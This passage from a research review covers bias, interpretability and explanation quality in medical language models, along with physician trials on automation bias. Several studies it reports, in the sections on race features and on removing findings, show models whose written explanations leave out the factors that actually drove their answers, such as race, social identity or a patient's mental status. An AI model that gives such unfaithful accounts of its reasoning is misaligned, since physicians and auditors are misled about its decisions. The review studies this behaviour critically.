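A patch that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.82 scores 0.80, because the increase is 80 per cent of the largest possible. Patching the middle layer gave the highest scores. Copying the activations unchanged had little effect, but when the researchers doubled them, every patient the model invented was male and the text was as fluent as before. The activations for "prostate", from a request about prostate cancer, had the same effect once scaled up. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar jobs.

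Of the patients the model generated with sarcoidosis, 69 per cent were Black, compared with a real share of about 38 per cent. Of those with hepatitis B, 74 per cent were Asian, compared with about 21 per cent. Information about race was spread across more layers than information about gender, so patching one layer changed these proportions less than it had for gender. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better.

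Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to look for bias in a more realistic task. They gave the model summaries of 1,000 hospital stays by women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. To test for gender bias, they replaced words such as "she" with neutral ones and patched in "male" or "female". The model predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. In a similar test for race, it predicted a risk 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white patients, although this gap varied widely with the wording of the question.

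Stating the patient's gender in the prompt gave a gap of 3.6 points, and stating race gave a gap of 4.3. For gender, an auditor could have learned the same from a swap test, without access to the model's internals. For race, patching gave a larger gap, perhaps because it reveals associations that the model suppresses when a prompt mentions race. But the researchers had doubled the activations, so the patch may also have been a stronger signal than any real note would contain.

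### Switching off race features

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied sparse autoencoders to two sizes of Gemma 2, using hospital discharge summaries. They trained a classifier to predict from the autoencoders' features whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race, so the classifier had to rely mostly on other clues.

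The most predictive feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", to conditions that are more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison. An auditor would have been unlikely to find these associations by searching for words about race. Ahsan and Wallace found similar ones in gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

To test whether the feature affects predictions, the researchers raised its activation while the model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the corresponding feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models also had to explain their judgments, and none of the explanations mentioned race.

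Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by setting race features to zero. They first asked the models to invent patients, as in the patching experiments, and switched off the one feature described above. On real hospital summaries, they inserted "African-American" or "white" and asked whether the patient was at risk of the condition. There they switched off seven or nine race-related features, depending on the model. They measured the gap between the two versions as

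$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Black})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{Black})} - \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{white})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{white})}$$

| Condition | Invented patients who are Black (%): before / with a prompt against stereotypes / with the feature off | Gap on real summaries | Reduction in the gap with the features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88 / 64 / 46 | 0.15 | None |
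| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85 / 71 / 52 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 99 / 84 / 73 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

A gap of 0.51 means the odds of a "yes" are about 1.7 times as high for the Black version of the same patient. With the features off, they are still nearly 1.6 times as high. In a test with 100 written cases in which every patient needed pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients, and switching off the features changed neither bias.

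Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the gap in four of the five tests. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, race is spread over many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing all of it could also remove information that the model needs for the diagnosis. It may also matter that a model has to generate a race when it makes up a patient, and the feature directly affects that output, whereas the real summaries already state the race. In that case, race may already have affected other features before the layer where the researchers intervened. Switching off features in five layers at once didn't help, but those layers were all in the second half of the model.

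Other evidence suggests that information about race is spread across many units. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) looked for individual units associated with race in three open models, using toxic statements and sentences from clinical notes, including indirect clues such as a patient's language or country of origin. For the indirect clues, the directions found for Black patients were linked to words such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean", and those for white patients to "Russia" and "Moscow". Reversing the effect of selected units changed some of the biased predictions, but much of the bias remained.

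A feature that fails to remove bias can still help an auditor find it. Ahsan and Wallace detected the gaps on real summaries by changing the stated race and comparing the answers, which needs no autoencoder. But the autoencoder's features pointed to prison and cocaine, and an auditor can now test how those words affect a prediction.

### Autoencoders trained on medical text

The autoencoders in these experiments were trained on general text, and their labels often didn't suit hospital notes. One feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements, and one labelled as about highways responded to "bypass" in descriptions of blood flow. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels from clinical examples, which takes few resources but leaves the features themselves unchanged.

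O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on medical text alone. An autoencoder has a fixed number of features and uses most of them for common patterns when trained on general text, so training only on medicine frees features for finer distinctions. At the same size and with the same number of active features, the medical autoencoders explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variation in the model's activations than the general ones. A simple linear model could also predict less of their reconstruction error, which suggests that they had missed fewer features. In both automated and human evaluations, the features matched medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

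This could reduce the loss of information that Smith and colleagues found when detecting harmful requests, though their further training on chat data only partly solved the problem.

The training text also differs from hospital notes. Of roughly 195,000 examples, 183,000 were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. These questions use full sentences and standard terms, while a hospital note might read "Pt is 42 yo AA female". An autoencoder trained on exam questions may have no feature for such shorthand. Even with better reconstruction, it wouldn't separate race from clinical concepts if the model itself mixes them. Someone could train an autoencoder on real hospital notes and repeat Ahsan and Wallace's test to see whether switching off its race features narrows the gap without making the predictions less accurate.

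## Written reasons for a diagnosis

An auditor decides whether a hospital should use a language model at all, whereas a physician who consults the model has to diagnose a particular patient. The model suggests a diagnosis and writes reasons for it. The physician has to judge whether those reasons hold for this patient, and remains responsible for the decision.

Physicians use differential diagnosis, in which they list the conditions that could explain the symptoms and rule them out. A patient who briefly loses consciousness may have had an epileptic seizure, a syncope (a faint caused by too little blood reaching the brain), or a psychogenic seizure, which looks epileptic but has psychological causes. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a patient who became dizzy during a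 game of Monopoly, stood up, and blacked out for less than 20 seconds without jerking. An earlier EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, had shown a pattern that could indicate epilepsy, but a later one suggested that the pattern was only drowsiness.

A written reason can set out the findings for and against each diagnosis in a neurologist's terms, such as "vasovagal syncope". It can explain that the earlier EEG is evidence for epilepsy and against syncope, and why that evidence is now weak, whereas a highlight on the EEG would show neither. A highlight also can't mark something the record doesn't mention, such as a psychiatric illness, even though its absence makes a psychogenic seizure less likely.

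### Three arguments for the same diagnosis

Liedeker and colleagues asked eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments to rate explanations for ten real cases. The diagnoses came from a Bayesian network, not a language model. The network links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities. The researchers used LIME and a search for counterfactuals (small changes that would alter the diagnosis) to pick out findings, then put them into fixed sentence templates. The table paraphrases the three arguments for one case of syncope.

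| Form | Argument |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The episodes happen only while standing or walking, and lying down can relieve them, so syncope is very likely. |
| Counterfactual | With clear triggers and a fluctuating course, a psychogenic seizure would be most likely. With epileptic patterns on the EEG and episodes that also began in other positions, an epileptic seizure would be. |
| Exclusion | There are no clear triggers and no epileptic patterns on the EEG, so an epileptic seizure is unlikely. There is no known psychiatric illness and no uncoordinated movement, so a psychogenic seizure is unlikely. |

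The physicians rated each argument from 1 to 5 on four statements. They found all three forms at least moderately comprehensible, with medians above 3, and rated attribution the most comprehensible and the most plausible. They rated completeness as moderate for attribution and low for the other two, although only those two discuss the competing diagnoses. For all three forms, most physicians said they wouldn't use a similar explanation with a colleague.

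Before seeing the generated arguments, the physicians had written their own. Most often they said that the case was typical of the diagnosis, an argument that fits none of the templates. Next most often they excluded the alternatives, a form of argument they later rated poorly. They may have done so because of the content. In the syncope case, the generated argument included the claim that there were no clear triggers, while one physician gave triggers as a reason for diagnosing syncope. In interviews, the physicians also complained that they weren't told how reliable the diagnoses and explanations were, and that easy and difficult cases got the same kinds of argument.

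Eight physicians rating ten cases give up to 80 ratings of each form on each statement, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the sample is effectively closer to eight than to 80. Liedeker and colleagues call some differences significant without reporting a statistical test. If physicians had no preference between two forms, at least six of the eight would still favour the same one 29 per cent of the time by chance. The ranking of the three forms is therefore tentative. The evidence that physicians were reluctant to use any of the forms with a colleague is more convincing, because the reluctance applied to all three and the interviews suggested reasons for it.

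The ratings can't show whether the arguments would improve a diagnosis. In eight of the ten cases, all eight physicians had already made the correct diagnosis, which left little to improve. The arguments also may not be faithful to the model. When LIME chose a finding that medical experts hadn't listed as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less important one that was on the list. This makes an argument more plausible, but it would also hide a model's reliance on an irrelevant finding.

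### Scoring reasons against experts' criteria

Physicians do not have time to rate thousands of explanations. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts agree once on a list of what matters for a task, so that a language model could score any number of explanations against it.

To save the experts' time, a language model first searched the literature and drafted the criteria. The experts, who included five surgeons and clinicians for the medical tasks, then removed, added and revised items. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are more likely to decline rapidly. Across all fields, the experts left about 90 per cent of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but approving a sensible list is also easier than noticing what is missing from it.

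The scoring has four steps, which GPT-5 mini carried out in the main experiments:

- It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
- It rejects claims that the patient's data don't support or that don't help to explain the prediction.
- It groups the remaining claims by criterion and gives each group 1 for full agreement with the criterion, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for none.
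- Each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the final score is the average over all claims.

If $K_i$ is the set of criteria that claim $i$ relates to and $A_k$ is the score of the group for criterion $k$, the score for $n$ claims is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k \in K_i} A_k$$

where rejected claims and claims that relate to no criterion count as 0.

Suppose an explanation for a high risk of sepsis contains four claims: the patient has a temperature of 38.9°C, has a fast heart rate, is at greater risk because they are 37, and looks distressed. One criterion requires at least two signs of inflammation from a checklist. The first two claims together meet it, so each scores 1. The claim about age contradicts the criterion on age, and the data include nothing about distress, so these two claims score 0 and the explanation's average score is 0.5. If the explanation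 left out the heart rate, the temperature alone would only partly meet the checklist criterion, and the average would fall to 0.17.

In the three medical tasks, the models had to mark safe and unsafe areas in images from gallbladder surgery, predict cardiac arrest from heart recordings (ECGs), and predict sepsis from measurements taken over time. None of the tasks used clinical notes. The table gives the scores when the researchers simply asked for an answer and an explanation.

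| Model | Gallbladder surgery | Sepsis | Cardiac arrest | Correct predictions of cardiac arrest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.538 | 0.425 | 0.539 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.757 | 0.410 | 0.522 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.753 | 0.376 | 0.675 | 45.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.677 | 0.355 | 0.529 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.697 | 0.511 | 0.315 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.685 | 0.562 | 0.337 | 38.5 |

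Scores for sepsis and cardiac arrest were mostly well below those in cosmology and psychology, which typically ranged from 0.63 to 0.91. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't consistently help. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the best reasons for its predictions of cardiac arrest but got fewer than half of these yes-or-no predictions right. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between score and accuracy across the seven tasks. A physician therefore can't assume that a well-argued prediction is probably correct.

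The scores also depend on which model does the scoring. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2 Pro ranked last of the six when GPT-5 mini scored the explanations, but first when Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, scored them. The researchers describe the rankings as largely consistent, which seems overstated for this task.

A more basic limitation is that the average covers only the claims an explanation makes, so an explanation with one well-chosen claim can score 1 even if it leaves out every finding that points to another diagnosis. The physicians who reviewed the sepsis results said that the explanations sometimes treated risk factors as diagnostic criteria, and that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than a set of scoring rules.

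### Removing a finding and asking again

An explanation can cite exactly the findings an expert would use even if those findings had no effect on the model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 30 questions from medical licensing exams, each of which describes a patient and offers several diagnoses or treatments. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrote the question to leave out one concept at a time. The model under test then answered every version 50 times, explaining its answer each time.

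If $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question and $P'(y)$ its probability after the removal, the effect of the concept is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_y P'(y)\,\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

The effect is zero if removing a concept changes nothing, and it grows as the model's answers shift. For example, if a model chooses therapy 80 per cent of the time and hospital admission 20 per cent, and removing a concept makes the split even, the effect is 0.22. If the split only moves to 78 and 22, the effect is about 0.001.

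The second quantity, EE, is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. It is negative if the model tends to mention the concepts that mattered least. Because a question contains few concepts, Matton and colleagues estimated these quantities with a statistical model that also uses data from the other questions.

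One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. In hospital she is alert and oriented but anorexic, insists she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. The table shows three of the concepts.

| Concept removed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / mentioned | GPT-4o: effect / mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 / 0% | 0.04 / 10% |
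| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 / 100% | 0.04 / 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 / 96% | 0.02 / 44% |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other concept in the question, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A physician reading them would have thought Claude based its choice on the patient's vital signs and refusal of treatment. Claude's faithfulness score for this question was −0.27, though the 90 per cent range was −0.75 to 0.22.

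The sentence reporting the patient's mental status also says she is anorexic. If GPT-4o removed both details, the large effect may be due mainly to the anorexia. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made errors and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. Two findings that support the same diagnosis cause the same problem that repeated sources cause for ContextCite, and here they can make an explanation that cites both look unfaithful.

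Over all 30 questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranges overlap so much (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) that the order means little. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on all three models, but some test results appeared in nearly every explanation and others in hardly any. On questions about social stereotypes, the two GPT models' explanations consistently left out people's social identity even when it changed the answers. Similarly, written reasons omitted race in the experiments on features inside models.

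All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method needs only a model's answers and works just as well on a current one. A physician won't run hundreds of altered questions for one patient, but a hospital could run them before it introduces a model, then warn its staff about the kinds of finding that the model's explanations tend to leave out.

### When the advice is wrong

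*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered in advance in *Trust or Verify?*. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

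| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score (%) | 84.9 | 73.3 | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct (%) | 90.5 | 76.1 | −18.3 |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the errors lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points. Physicians could ignore GPT-4o, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

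The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice does. No group worked without GPT-4o, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice is also worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI.

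Unlike the trial in Pakistan, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasons that came with the advice. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including its errors, in one of three formats. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

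| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain in accuracy over no advice (points) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 | 30 |

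Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Some of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format still did better after a statistical adjustment for correctness, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where the format didn't affect whether GPT-4 was right.

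Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion most often when they were given a list of competing diagnoses, even though this format looks most like what clinicians ask for. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. The cases differed between formats, so the wrong first diagnoses may have been more tempting than the errors in the other formats. The short reasons also supported each diagnosis without weighing the findings against it.

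*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found a similar limit with text-only records of rare blood diseases. Models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased outputs removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

In an earlier and better-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed clinicians written cases with predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one. Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and its explanations than when working alone. With the systematically biased predictions, they were 11.3 points less accurate than when working alone, and explanations didn't prevent the loss.

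That model read chest images, and its explanations marked areas of the image, so the experiment didn't test written reasons. Marking an area, like highlighting a word, shows where the model found something but not why that supports the diagnosis. Written reasons could do better in principle, although wrong ones misled lay readers who were checking factual claims. Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong suggestions, at least with images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammogram study in which wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

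Physicians might instead benefit from an indication of how reliable the advice is, which Liedeker and colleagues' participants missed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three models of different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other physicians' (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

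The researchers had planted those errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The models may be worse at detecting errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The physician could then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.
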